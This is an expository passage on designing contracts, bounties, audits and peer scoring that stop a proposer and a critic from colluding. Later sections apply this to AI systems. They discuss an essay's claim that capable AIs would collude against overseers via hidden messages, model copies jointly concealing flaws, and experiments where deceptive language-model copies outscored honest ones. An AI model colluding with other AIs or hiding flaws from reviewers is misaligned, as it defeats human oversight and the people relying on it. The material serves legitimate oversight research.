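So far, the proposer and the critic have known everything about each other's position, but in practice they have to bargain, and each may hide something. Suppose the critic can earn a reward of 4 by reporting, and nothing is wasted in secret payments. Silence is worth either 6 or 11 to the proposer, with equal probability, and only the proposer knows which. If the critic asks for 6, the proposer always agrees, and the critic gains 2 compared with reporting. If the critic asks for 11, the proposer agrees only half the time, but the critic then gains 7, or 3.5 on average. A critic that wants the highest average gain therefore asks for 11, and half of the deals that would have benefited both sides fall through without the company paying anything extra.

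Laffont and Martimort built a theory on this difficulty in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997). They model a third party who organises the side contract and must give each colluder a reason to tell the truth, so the organiser has the same problem as the designer. They find that if one participant's private information reveals nothing about the other's, collusion does not reduce the designer's payoff as long as she can write a separate contract for each, but it does if the rules have to treat both alike.

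Collusion hurts the designer more when the participants' private information is correlated. Without collusion, she can check their reports against one another and leave them almost no profit from what they know. Participants who coordinate their reports can defeat these checks. Laffont and Martimort (2000) study this problem in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* for a public good, such as a bridge whose value to each user is known only to that user. They prove a version of the collusion-proofness principle for colluders with private information. Under collusion, the best rules no longer produce the efficient outcome that the designer could have reached without it.

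### Selling the pair the consequences

Che and Kim (2006) conclude more optimistically, in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, that collusion costs the designer nothing in a large class of cases with risk-neutral participants, including many where their private information is correlated. The approach is like selling a business to the people who run it. The designer arranges the payments so that her own net payoff is the same whatever the participants report, which means a group that coordinates its lies can only take money from its own members. Payments among the participants keep each of them honest.

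Tirole noted a simple case of this. If the employer can observe what the work earns, he can take a fixed sum and leave the rest to the engineer. An engineer who doesn't mind risk then has every reason to be strict with the worker.

In the software example, suppose a flawed program costs the company 30 if it passes. The company could require the two contractors to guarantee that they will together repay that loss. Concealing the flaw would then earn them 10 and cost them 30, so no side deal could make it profitable. For this to work, the company must be able to observe the loss and trace it to the flaw, and the contractors must be able to afford to repay 30. They must also decide separately whether to sign, because Che and Kim's result covers participants who collude after accepting the contract. Adversarial review is most useful where losses are hardest to observe and trace, because a company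 that could wait and measure the damage would have less need of a critic.

### When tolerating some bribery is cheaper

Some critics would report a flaw without any reward, but a company that cannot identify them has to pay every critic to be sure that the corruptible ones report too. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) analyses whether a company that hires an auditor to check on a manager should deter collusion between the two or allow it. Deterring collusion is costly because honest auditors also collect the reward for refusing a bribe, but if the company allows collusion, dishonest auditors weaken the deterrent against the manager's misconduct.

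With the reward at 8.8 and flaws in one program in five, preventing bribery costs 0.2 × 8.8 = 1.76 per program, ignoring the fines and any cut in the critic's fixed fee. Suppose instead that the company offers no reward, one critic in five is corruptible, and each flawed program that passes costs the company 30. It then loses 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 = 1.2 per program, so tolerating bribery is cheaper. But proposers who learn that a bribe sometimes works may test their programs less. If the share of flawed programs rises from 20 to 30 per cent as a result, tolerating bribery costs 1.8 per program, slightly more than preventing it.

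This doesn't contradict the collusion-proofness principle, which assumes that the company knows what deals are possible. Here the company doesn't know whether the critic would take a bribe.

### Leniency and bounties

A designer can also weaken the colluders' trust in each other. Antitrust authorities do this through leniency, which spares a cartel member from punishment if it confesses. The United States redesigned its policy in 1993 so that a firm can escape criminal sanctions by confessing before an investigation opens, or during one if the authorities cannot yet prove collusion (Motta and Polo, 2003). Idowu and colleagues report that the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the European truck cartel.

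Suppose the proposer and the critic each make 5 from a false verdict. An audit exposes them one time in ten, and each then loses the 5 and pays a fine of 20. If both stay silent, each expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. Now suppose the first to confess gives up its gain but pays no fine, while its partner pays 20. Confessing alone earns 0, so a colluder that is sure its partner will stay silent still does better by staying silent too. If both try to confess, each has an even chance of being first and loses 10 on average, which is better than the 20 it would lose by staying silent while the other confessed. In this example, confessing becomes the better choice once a colluder thinks its partner is more than 20 per cent likely to confess.

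A bounty gives each colluder a reason to confess even if it doesn't suspect its partner. If the first to confess also receives its partner's fine of 20, confessing is more profitable than staying silent, whatever the partner does. The company spends nothing, because the partner's fine funds the bounty.

Two colluders gain nothing jointly from confessing, so they would bind themselves to silence if they could. A bounty of this kind works only because no court will enforce such a deal. Spagnolo argues in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that collusion between auditors and managers has the same features that well-designed leniency and reward programmes exploit in cartels. He has long worked on these programmes and says that his survey reflects strong views.

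Rewards for individuals can be cheaper still. Suppose five engineers at the critic's firm know about the flaw, and the company offers 3 to the first who reports it. The company pays at most 3, but the proposer has to pay each engineer at least 3 to keep them all silent. That comes to at least 15, more than the 11 that silence is worth.

Leniency can also strengthen a deal. A critic who has kept quiet in return for a promised payment can threaten to confess if the money doesn't arrive, and leniency makes the threat more believable by reducing the penalty for confessing. Colluders may also punish anyone who confesses, which deters confession if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule for pricing algorithms that addresses this kind of punishment. The first seller to abandon a high collusive price receives a guarantee of its revenue, payable only if the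 others then cut their own prices to punish it. Since punishment no longer hurts the defector, the others have no reason to try it, and in theory the authority never has to pay. A company could similarly guarantee work to a critic whose former partners stop hiring it after it exposes them.

### Two clouds that check each other

Two parties who want to cheat a third can sometimes enforce their deal without a court by using a smart contract. Anyone can write one of these programs, which run on a shared computer network, hold money, and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met.

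*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, 2017) uses smart contracts to make cloud providers check each other. A client cannot easily tell whether a cloud's answer is right, and cryptographic methods for proving it are expensive. The client therefore has two clouds do the same task and compares their answers. This fails if the clouds avoid the work by agreeing on the same wrong answer, so Dong designs contracts that create distrust between them. Dong proves that the contracts are effective against rational clouds under certain assumptions. Dong also ran the contracts on Ethereum, a public network for smart contracts, where the client paid only a small transaction fee on top of the price of the two computations.

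A simplified version with three contracts and invented numbers shows how this can work. The client pays each cloud 10, and the computation costs a cloud 6. Each cloud lodges a deposit of 20. If the answers match, both clouds get their pay and their deposits back. If they differ, a trusted referee repeats the computation for a fee of 5. The cloud with the wrong answer forfeits its pay and its deposit, and the other receives that deposit, less the referee's fee, as a bonus of 15. Two honest clouds each make 4. Two clouds that submit the same made-up answer each make 10, but either could make 10 − 6 + 15 = 19 by betraying the other and computing honestly. Betrayal is more profitable than collusion whenever the deposit exceeds the cost of the computation plus the referee's fee.

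The clouds respond with a contract of their own. The leader promises the follower a bribe of 1 if both submit the agreed wrong answer, and each deposits 30. If only one cloud submits something else, it forfeits its deposit to the other. A follower that computes honestly now makes 19 − 30 = −11, compared with 11 from keeping the deal. The leader makes 9 from keeping the deal and would also lose 11 by breaking it. Each cloud now does better by submitting the agreed wrong answer, whatever the other does.

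The client counters with a contract that rewards informers. The first cloud to report the plot publicly submits the agreed wrong answer and secretly sends the client the right one. The client has the referee check the answers and publicly takes both clouds' deposits, then secretly pays the informer 45, which covers its deposit, its pay of 10 and the bonus of 15. The informer also keeps its bribe, because it hasn't visibly broken the colluders' contract.

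| What the clouds do | Client's first contract only | With the colluders' contract | With the informer's contract as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compute honestly | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Both submit the agreed wrong answer | 10 and 10 | 9 and 11 | 9 and 11 |
| Leader cheats, follower openly computes | −20 and 19 | 10 and −11 | 10 and −11 |
| Leader cheats, follower secretly informs | not available | not available | −21 and 20 |

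Each cell lists the leader's profit first. Informing earns the follower 20 instead of 11, and the leader could gain the same way by informing first. Each cloud can foresee this, so neither has much reason to sign the colluders' contract. The client can discourage false alarms by making an informer pay the referee's fee if the report is wrong.

The scheme depends on secrecy. If the colluders' contract could wait until the informer's payment became visible, it could still take the 30, and informing would earn −10. The scheme also requires a task with a single right answer that a referee can recompute. Judging whether a program is safe to install rarely meets this requirement, although checking whether a particular line contains a particular error may.

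### Staged flaws

If the reward for reporting a flaw exceeds the proposer's fine, a colluding pair can profit by planting flaws and reporting them. If the company adds 5 of its own money to the reward for each flaw, as in the earlier calculation, a pair that plants one flaw in each of twenty programs gains 100, minus the cost of planting them.

Waste in secret payments works against this scheme too. The critic collects the reward r, but the proposer pays the fine F and the cost k of planting the flaw, and will want the critic to make good both. This costs the critic (1 + λ)(F + k). If G is what the proposer expects to gain from concealing a real flaw, its stake in silence is G + F. A reward that outbids the bribe without inviting staged flaws therefore has to satisfy

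(G + F)/(1 + λ) ≤ r ≤ (1 + λ)(F + k)

Suppose G is 5, λ is 0.25 and k is zero. With a fine of 6, the reward must be at least 8.8 to prevent bribery and at most 7.5 to prevent staging, so no reward prevents both. With a fine of 10, any reward from 12 to 12.5 prevents both, and with a fine of 20, any reward from 20 to 25 does. If the proposer and the critic have the same owner, no money is lost in secret payments between them, so λ is zero. In that case, no reward prevents both unless planting a flaw costs at least as much as concealing one earns.

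Audits widen the range by lowering G. In the earlier example, an audit that finds the flaw one time in five reduces G to zero, and a reward equal to the fine then prevents both kinds of deal. The cloud contracts also make staged plots unprofitable, because the informer's bonus comes out of the other cloud's deposit. A pair that staged a plot and exposed it would make 20 − 21 = −1, while honest work would earn 8. The company can also refuse to pay for flaws in code that the proposer changed after learning who would review it.

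Contractors can also plant flaws as a distraction. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) shows that when firms collude on several products, linking leniency for one product to confessions about another can reduce detection and deterrence, because firms gain a reason to form "sacrificial cartels" in minor products to protect more valuable ones. A pair of contractors could likewise expose a trivial flaw to earn leniency for a serious one. The company can remove this motive by treating each flaw separately and paying according to the harm it would have done.

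Idowu and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents, which might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards for confessing. They conclude that these rewards have to be large enough to break up collusion but too small to make reporting the most profitable activity. The inequality above suggests that sometimes no reward meets both conditions, and that the designer then has to change the fines or the audits first.

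### Would capable AI systems collude anyway?

These contracts assume that the designer controls the money. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (If Anyone Builds It) disputes that this would hold for very capable AI systems. It compares the arrangement to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children may use a treasure chest to reward any sociopath who informs on the others, but they won't stay in power once the sociopaths can take the chest.

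Under Tirole's constraint, no reward can exceed the value of a side deal that also gives the colluders the reward fund. The essay adds that the stake would be enormous if people used AI systems to work out how to align a superintelligence, because success would end misaligned systems' chances of taking control. It also argues that secret cooperation would be easy, since current systems can send each other hidden messages even when developers trained them separately. That would mean a small λ. The designer would also need monitors clever enough to detect the other systems' tricks but too limited to be a threat themselves.

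The point about the treasure chest is correct, and better contracts do not answer it. But it applies to systems that can seize whatever the designer could offer or withhold. It doesn't show that weaker systems would collude, or that contracts would be useless with them. The essay's analogy also assumes that sociopaths who start out fighting each other will manage to unite. They would still have to divide the treasure, and each would have to trust the others not to inform while the children were still in charge. A designer can make that trust harder to establish, as the cloud contracts do. The essay's authors would probably reply that such an arrangement has to work the first time, and that its complexity mainly makes its weak point harder to find.

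Idowu and colleagues cite some evidence that incentives and variety affect simpler systems. In one simulation, pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error reliably settled into collusion. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply, approaching zero for large penalties. In another study, using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion between language models. Both results concern prices, which anyone can observe, whereas hiding a flaw can be penalised only if somebody knows the flaw is there.

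### Copies that make the same choice

A proposer and a critic may be two copies of one AI model, or close relatives. This can defeat a bounty, which relies on each colluder's fear of what the other will do. In the earlier example, the colluders expect 2.5 each from silence, and the first to confess collects its partner's fine of 20. If they are copies that always choose alike, they either both stay silent and expect 2.5 each, or both rush to confess and average 0, since each is equally likely to win 20 or lose 20. Silence is better for both, so the bounty that broke up a deal between strangers has no effect on them.

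Whether a system confesses depends largely on how it reasons about its copy. If it takes the copy's choice as given, it will confess, because confessing has the higher payoff whatever the copy does. It may stay silent if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and with these numbers it does so when it thinks the two choices will match more than about 94 per cent of the time. Training could also produce silence without this reasoning. If a developer runs a model against itself and keeps the versions whose copies score best on average, versions that stay silent will do better than versions that confess.

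Perfectly matched copies act as if they share their money, so the designer must again pay the pair more than it can earn from concealment. In this example, the bounty has to exceed 25 when the fine is 20, and the company pays the difference between the two. The pair can then profit by staging flaws.

Tolerating a little bribery is also harder to justify when the critics are copies of one model. If one human critic in five is corruptible, the company can expect most critics to report the flaw, and it can compare their findings. But if a model has a one in five chance of being corruptible, there is the same chance that every copy will conceal the flaw and that comparing their reports won't reveal it.

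The obvious remedy is to use different models. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same Schelling point, an option that people or programs choose without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. They recommend mixing architectures, training procedures and developers. Variety makes two systems less likely to reach the same decision without exchanging messages, but it will not prevent collusion by itself if separately trained models can exchange hidden messages, as the essay on the city of sociopaths claims. Even copies may diverge if they see different information. A proposer and a critic have different instructions and stakes, so the assumption that copies will make the same decision is most plausible for two critics in the same role.

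### Whom to reward and whom to punish

A bounty for informers also works only if the participant knows it is colluding. A model that drifted into collusion during training may have no internal representation of the arrangement, and so nothing to report. Idowu and colleagues add that a model's report may consist of probabilities or opaque summaries, which are harder to check than a human whistleblower's emails. Participants could also make false accusations, and a flood of them could overwhelm the company if checking each one takes a lot of computation. Requiring a critic to point to a specific line of code largely avoids this problem when the critic reports a flaw, but evidence that another participant agreed to hide a flaw is much harder to supply.

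When models collude, it may be unclear what to punish. Investigators can trace a human cartel's decision to the person who made it, but Idowu and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify which of a model's weights or training episodes produced a collusive result. Models with the same training data can also make the same mistakes independently, so similar behaviour may not indicate a deal. An informer's contract that took deposits from every pair with matching errors would punish some pairs that had never colluded.

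Leniency gives little incentive to a model whose developer can redeploy it with a clean record. The natural response is to collect deposits from the company that operates the model, which has a bank account and a legal identity. Idowu and colleagues object that this may penalise organisations for behaviour they never programmed. Economically, this is less of a defect than it sounds, because the operator chooses which models to use and can avoid pairing a model with its own copy. But if one operator supplies both the proposer and the critic, one model's fine funds the other's bounty and the money returns to the same account, so the payments give the operator no reason to stop the models from colluding.

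## Scoring participants against one another

The contracts so far depend on somebody who can check a flaw once a critic has pointed it out. Sometimes nobody can, for instance when a manager asks several critics whether a program will be easy to maintain. The manager can still compare their answers using peer scoring, which pays each participant according to how its report relates statistically to the others' reports. This can make honesty each participant's best choice even if the manager never learns the truth.

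Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of a homeowner who hires a plumber and then rates him. Good plumbers satisfy 90 per cent of their clients and bad ones 15 per cent, and she starts out 80 per cent sure that hers is good. If he does good work, she expects another client to be satisfied with probability 0.87. If he does bad work, this falls to 0.39. The rating site pays her $1.54 if she and another client both rate him positively, $2.62 if both rate him negatively, and nothing if they disagree. After good work, she expects 0.87 × 1.54 = $1.34 from a positive rating and 0.13 × 2.62 = $0.34 from a negative one. After bad work, she expects $0.60 from a positive rating and $1.60 from a negative one. In both cases, she expects to earn a dollar more by rating honestly, as long as the other client is honest.

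The two payments differ because bad work is rarer than good work. If she had started out 95 per cent sure that the plumber was good, she would expect another client to be satisfied with probability 0.67 even after he did bad work for her. Equal payments for agreeing with the other client would then lead her to hide her complaint.

### A bet on the other report

An example by Bergemann and colleagues shows how to pay a participant for a report that the other participant will not make. In a software version, two critics examine a program that is sound half the time. If it is sound, neither finds anything. If it has a flaw, exactly one critic notices it, and it is equally likely to be either. Call a critic that has found nothing type H and one that has found the flaw type L. A type H critic believes that the other is also H with probability 2/3. A type L critic knows that the other is H, so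 paying critics for agreement would tempt it not to report the flaw.

The designer instead treats each report as a bet on the other critic's report. If a critic reports type t and the other reports type s, the quadratic score pays the first critic

q(t, s) = 2β_t(s) − Σ_r β_t(r)²

Here β_t(s) is the probability that a critic of type t assigns to the other critic being type s, and the sum runs over all types r. A critic with true beliefs β who reports a type with beliefs b expects a score of Σβ² − Σ(β − b)². The first term does not depend on the report, so lying lowers the expected score by the squared distance between the two sets of beliefs.

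| | Other critic reports H | Other critic reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Critic reports L | 1 | −1 |

A type H critic expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth, which is 2/9 more than the 1/3 it expects from claiming a flaw. A type L critic expects 1 from telling the truth, which is also 2/9 more than the 7/9 it expects from hiding the flaw.

The critics may also have an outside stake. In the example, each would like to sign off the program whatever its condition, while the designer wants signatures only if neither critic has found a flaw. She subtracts the value of signing from the reward, so that a critic gains nothing by signing, and threatens an unlimited penalty for disobedience. More generally, suppose a participant can gain at most M from outside by lying. The designer multiplies the score by a number Λ of at least M/δ, where δ is the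 smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. In the example δ is 2/9, so a Λ of 45 is enough to offset a gain of 10 from lying.

### Where the idea comes from, and what it assumes

Economists developed this logic for auctions. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) considers a seller who does not know what the bidders would pay, while the bidders have information about each other. The seller can attach to each possible bid a side bet on what the rivals will bid. Bidders break even on this bet on average if they are honest and lose money if they lie, so the seller can raise the stakes until no lie is worthwhile. She can then charge the winner everything the item is worth to them. On average she earns as much as if she had known every bidder's valuation.

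Such bets exist only if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. Otherwise, a bet that loses money for every liar would also lose money for the honest type. Bergemann and colleagues only need the beliefs to differ, because their designer can hand out rewards for free and does not mind if honest agents profit.

When types have similar beliefs, the method depends heavily on rewards being free and unlimited. If one type gives the other critic a 67 per cent chance of being H and another type gives it 66 per cent, the squared distance between their beliefs is 0.0002, so outweighing a lie worth 10 takes a Λ of 50,000. Few people or firms would accept such bets. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a later result by Robert that the seller can no longer collect the full value if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability.

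The designer also has to know what each type believes about the others. *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* argues that an auctioneer may have good data on what bidders will pay, but hardly ever on their beliefs about one another, which nobody observes. Those beliefs may also fail to reveal how much a bidder values the item, because two bidders with different valuations but the same expectations of their rivals will accept the same bets. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that the claim that the method works in nearly all cases depends on a technical assumption about which combinations of beliefs are possible.

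### What two critics can earn by lying together

Bergemann and colleagues prove that neither critic gains by lying alone. The calculations below, which are not from their paper, use the paper's scores to show what the critics could gain by acting together.

An honest critic is type H three times out of four, so its average score is 3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 1 = 2/3. If both critics agree to always report H, each scores 7/9, which is 1/9 more than with honesty, and every flawed program passes. But a critic that expects the other to report H can score 1 by reporting L, which is 2/9 more than it gets by keeping the agreement. The agreement therefore needs enforcement, through a side contract or the prospect of meeting again. If one betrayal would end the agreement for good, a critic that expects more than two further reviews with the same partner does better to keep it.

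A slightly more elaborate deal is self-enforcing. A go-between secretly rolls a die and tells each critic only what that critic should report. On a one, he tells the first critic to report L and the second to report H. On a two, he swaps the instructions, and on any other roll he tells both to report H. A critic told to report H thinks the other was told the same with probability 4/5, so it expects 29/45 from obeying and 27/45 from switching to L. A critic told to report L earns 1 from obeying and 7/9 from switching to H. Each critic therefore does best to obey if the other does, and averages 19/27, compared with 18/27 for honesty. Their reports depend only on the die, so they contain no information about the program.

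The designer cannot fix this by raising Λ, because that multiplies the gain from collusion as well as the gain from honesty.

### Agreeing on something easier than the truth

In the plumber example, clients can collude without a die or a contract. If they all give negative ratings, each earns $2.62, compared with an average of $1.40 for honest ratings. A client who gives the only positive rating earns nothing because it matches no other, so nobody gains by deviating alone.

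Jurca and Faltings respond by comparing each rating with at least four others and paying more for matching all but one of them than for matching them all. Real services fail now and then, so perfect agreement is suspicious. For example, the site could pay $6 for a positive rating if exactly three of four other ratings are positive, and $4 for a negative rating if exactly one of the four is positive. If the other clients are honest, a client still does best by being honest and earns $1.51 on average, while clients who all give the same rating earn nothing.

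Five clients who share their earnings can still beat this simple version. If four rate the plumber positively and one negatively, the four collect $6 each. Jurca and Faltings look for payments that resist collusion in cases that differ by how many participants collude, whether they can follow different strategies and whether they can pay each other. They consider protection impossible if everyone colludes and can share money, which amounts to one person controlling all the accounts.

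Other schemes collect reports on many items and subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Reviewers who approve everything earn nothing, because they would agree just as often if they reviewed different items. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why subtracting chance agreement is not enough. In its main example, students grade each other's essays. Judging an essay takes careful reading, but anyone can see how long it is, so students could agree more often than chance by grading on length alone.

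Suppose half the essays are good, half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Careful readers agree on 80 per cent of the essays. Subtracting the 50 per cent agreement expected by chance gives them a score of 0.3. Students who don't read the essays and just call the long ones good and the short ones bad always agree, so they score 0.5.

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For every scheme that uses only the participants' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, there are settings in which all participants prefer to report something irrelevant. This happens because a worthless signal can have the same statistical pattern as careful judgements, so reporting it earns the same pay without the effort. It is less clear how often people take advantage of this. They describe the experiments as mixed, with honest reports in some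 studies and collusion on uninformative ones in another.

### Adding a few checked cases

A teacher can avoid the problem by having a trusted assistant grade some of the essays. Gao and colleagues find that, for the rest, she does better to pay a flat amount than to use peer scores.

Suppose a student will read an essay carefully if doing so earns at least 1 more on average than judging it by length. When the assistant has checked the essay, careful reading earns 10 more on average. If unchecked essays earn students the same reward however they are graded, checking one in ten is enough, since 0.1 × 10 = 1.

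Now suppose the teacher pays ten times the peer score for each unchecked essay, so careful students earn 3 and students who go by length earn 5. She has to check a quarter of the essays to make a class of careful readers as well off as a class that goes by length. Even then, no student wants to be the only careful reader, because their peer pay would fall from 5 to zero. She has to check 40 per cent to change this.

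Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, the flat payment never needs more checks than any of the peer-scoring schemes they survey. It also makes honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do, so students gain nothing by colluding. They report that such a grading system worked well in a large class over three years. However, they compare schemes only by the number of checks and treat payments as free, which suits grades or points better than money. They also assume that the teacher chooses which essays to check without looking at the reports. If she checked essays more often when their reports were suspiciously uniform, peer comparison might be useful.

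### Jurors who earn more by siding with the majority

Some online courts have no trusted assistant and pay jurors for voting with the majority. Kleros, a service on the Ethereum network, uses a similar rule and had reportedly settled more than a thousand disputes by 2023. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2023) models jurors who care only about their pay and their effort. Effort makes a well-informed juror more likely to form the right opinion and a misinformed juror more likely to form the wrong one, and jurors do not know which kind they are.

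It is an equilibrium for no juror to make any effort, whatever the payments are. The payments reward agreement, and jurors can agree on either verdict, so every equilibrium that tends to produce the right verdict has a counterpart in which each juror does the opposite and the wrong verdict results just as often.

The equilibrium jurors reach therefore depends on where they start. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors who began with an honest effort, enough to give the well-informed an 82 per cent chance of being right, and then, for 50 rounds, responded to the previous vote. If voting with the majority paid less than about 2.5 times the cost of one unit of effort, verdicts were mostly random. Above that, they were mostly right when enough jurors were well informed and mostly wrong when too few were. When the jurors started with very little effort, verdicts were mostly random even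 when the payment was 3 times the cost. Higher pay made the jurors follow the initial majority more reliably.

The model assumes that jurors do not communicate. An outsider with a stake in the verdict could exploit the rule cheaply. Suppose a proposer publicly promises that if jurors vote for it and end up in the minority, it will pay each of them slightly more than the court pays a juror in the majority. Each juror then earns more by voting for the proposer, however the others vote. If they all vote for it, they are the majority, the court pays them, and the proposer owes nothing. The jurors only have to believe the promise, which a smart contract could guarantee.

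### Peer scoring of language models

For AI systems, the designer may be able to estimate beliefs that she could not observe in people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model for this, which they call the expert. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The expert estimates the probability of participant t's answer A_t, first on its own and then given participant s's answer A_s. Participant s scores

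log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

and the same calculation runs for every pairing and every expert. If reading one answer raises the estimated probability of another from 10 to 20 per cent, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Qiu and colleagues reason that a well-informed answer should help to predict even the mistaken ones, much as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

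To test the score as a training signal, they first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the one with the higher peer score. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the second round of training never used the correct answers, that round recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters did.

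Small experts also did well at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. A model used as an ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer scoring still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself and so depends more on what it reads, which means a misleading answer lowers its author's score more.

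The scores are noisy on single questions. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant models, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions. The correlation between a model's average peer score and its actual accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, higher peer scores were associated with slightly more wrong answers, and a model of that size worked better as a judge.

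The theoretical guarantees are limited. If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. But the proof assumes each participant has a single private answer per question, and Gao and colleagues object that participants usually have other things to coordinate on. When beliefs differ, the guarantee is only approximate and requires many models. With four possible answers, modest disagreement (the two constants that measure it add up to 1), a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts, while the experiments used a handful of each.

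Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover collusion, and they report initial tests with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better when the copies were evenly split, and results were mixed when three were deceptive. Even then, a deceptive copy would generally have scored higher if it alone had switched to honesty.

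These copies followed similar instructions to deceive and had no plan to raise each other's scores. The tests are therefore better evidence of faults that copies of a model share than of deals between them.

### Making one agent's reward depend on another's action

Bergemann and colleagues also show how to compare two agents' actions, a₁ and a₂. Both agents know θ, the action the designer wants each of them to choose, but agent i prefers θ + b_i and loses the square of its action's distance from that point. The designer cannot observe θ or the biases b₁ and b₂. A coupled reward depends on the gap between the actions, D = a₂ − a₁, so each agent's best choice depends on what the other does.

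If the biases are equal and opposite, the reward formula reduces to a penalty for disagreement. Each agent loses

(D²/2)(1/η − 1)

where η is a small number that the designer chooses. Suppose a repair will take ten weeks, and one agent would like to say 14 and the other 6. Without a penalty, they say exactly that. With η at 0.1, each loses 4.5 times the squared gap, and their estimates move to 10.4 and 9.6. With η at 0.01, they move to 10.04 and 9.96. The penalty only pushes the estimates together. They meet near ten because the agents pull away from it equally hard in opposite directions.

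The general scheme allows biases of different sizes, provided that both lie on a known curve, b₂ = f(b₁), which slopes downwards and passes through zero. The biases then always have opposite signs, and either one determines the other. In equilibrium, the gap D equals η(b₂ − b₁), so the designer can work out both biases from D and the curve. The formula adjusts each agent's reward to cancel that agent's bias. Both actions end up within η|b₂ − b₁|/2 of θ, and the designer can bring them as close to θ as she likes by choosing a small enough η.

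If the designer is slightly wrong about the curve, shrinking η does not remove the resulting errors. Suppose the designer assumes equal and opposite biases, but the second agent actually wants to report 8 weeks. With η at 0.1, the estimates are 11.3 and 10.7, and both approach 11 as η shrinks. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to couple rewards when the biases do not lie on a known curve.

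Collusion does no harm when the agents' biases are equal and opposite. In the first example, two agents that maximised their joint payoff would report 10.2 and 9.8, which are closer to the truth than the reports they would make separately. But if both want to report 14, they do so and incur no penalty, even without a deal. A shared outside stake has this effect. A critic that hopes for work from the proposer wants the same verdict as the proposer, so a penalty for disagreement gives it another reason to keep quiet about a flaw.

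## Audits, planted errors and deposits

If all the critics want the same false verdict, comparing their reports cannot expose it, but examining the program itself can. Companies use critics largely because examining every program thoroughly would be too expensive, but they can still audit a random sample. The proposer and the critic must decide whether to conceal a flaw before they know whether their program will be audited, so auditing a few programs makes concealment less profitable in all of them.

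### The lowest sufficient audit rate

If an audit never misses a flaw, the lowest sufficient audit rate is the break-even detection probability from the earlier inequality:

q = (B − N)/(B + D)

B is the pair's gain if a flawed program passes, D is the pair's deposits, and N is what the pair earns by exposing the flaw. If B is $10,000, D is $40,000 and N is zero, the company has to audit one program in five.

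This rate is high enough only for programs with modest stakes. If passing a flawed program is worth 40 to the pair, the company has to audit half of the programs with those stakes. It therefore does better to audit more often when the stakes are higher than to audit all programs at the same rate.

Limited liability raises the required audit rate by capping D. The cap causes further trouble when one deposit covers several programs, because the pair can lose it only once. Suppose a pair with a deposit of 40 delivers ten flawed programs and conceals all the flaws. If the company audits one program in five, the pair keeps on average 80 of its 100 in gains and loses the deposit with probability 0.89, for a profit of about 44. The company would have to audit 60 per cent of the programs to remove that profit. It is cheaper to examine all of the pair's work as soon as one audit finds a flaw. The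 pair then risks all its gains at once, so auditing one program in five is enough again.

### An audit rate the company will keep to

Suppose the company announces that it will audit one program in five, and the contractors believe it and stop concealing flaws. Every audit then finds no concealed flaws, and the company can save money by quietly skipping the next one. Contractors who foresee this will not believe the announcement.

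Game theorists study this problem in inspection games, where an inspector with limited resources checks on somebody who would gain by breaking a rule. The company would have no reason to audit contractors who never concealed flaws, but without audits they would have a reason to conceal them. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the basic model, in which the only equilibrium is for both sides to act at random, so some violations always occur.

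For example, suppose an audit costs the company 2, a flawed program that passes costs it 30, and forfeited deposits go to charity. Auditing is worthwhile only if at least one program in fifteen hides a flaw. In equilibrium, contractors conceal flaws that often, the company audits one program in five, and its losses and audits together cost it 2 per program. If the company could commit to auditing slightly more than one in five, contractors would stop concealing flaws and its cost would fall to about 0.4 per program. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call it leadership when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. A company could commit itself by paying an outside auditor in advance and letting a public lottery choose the programs.

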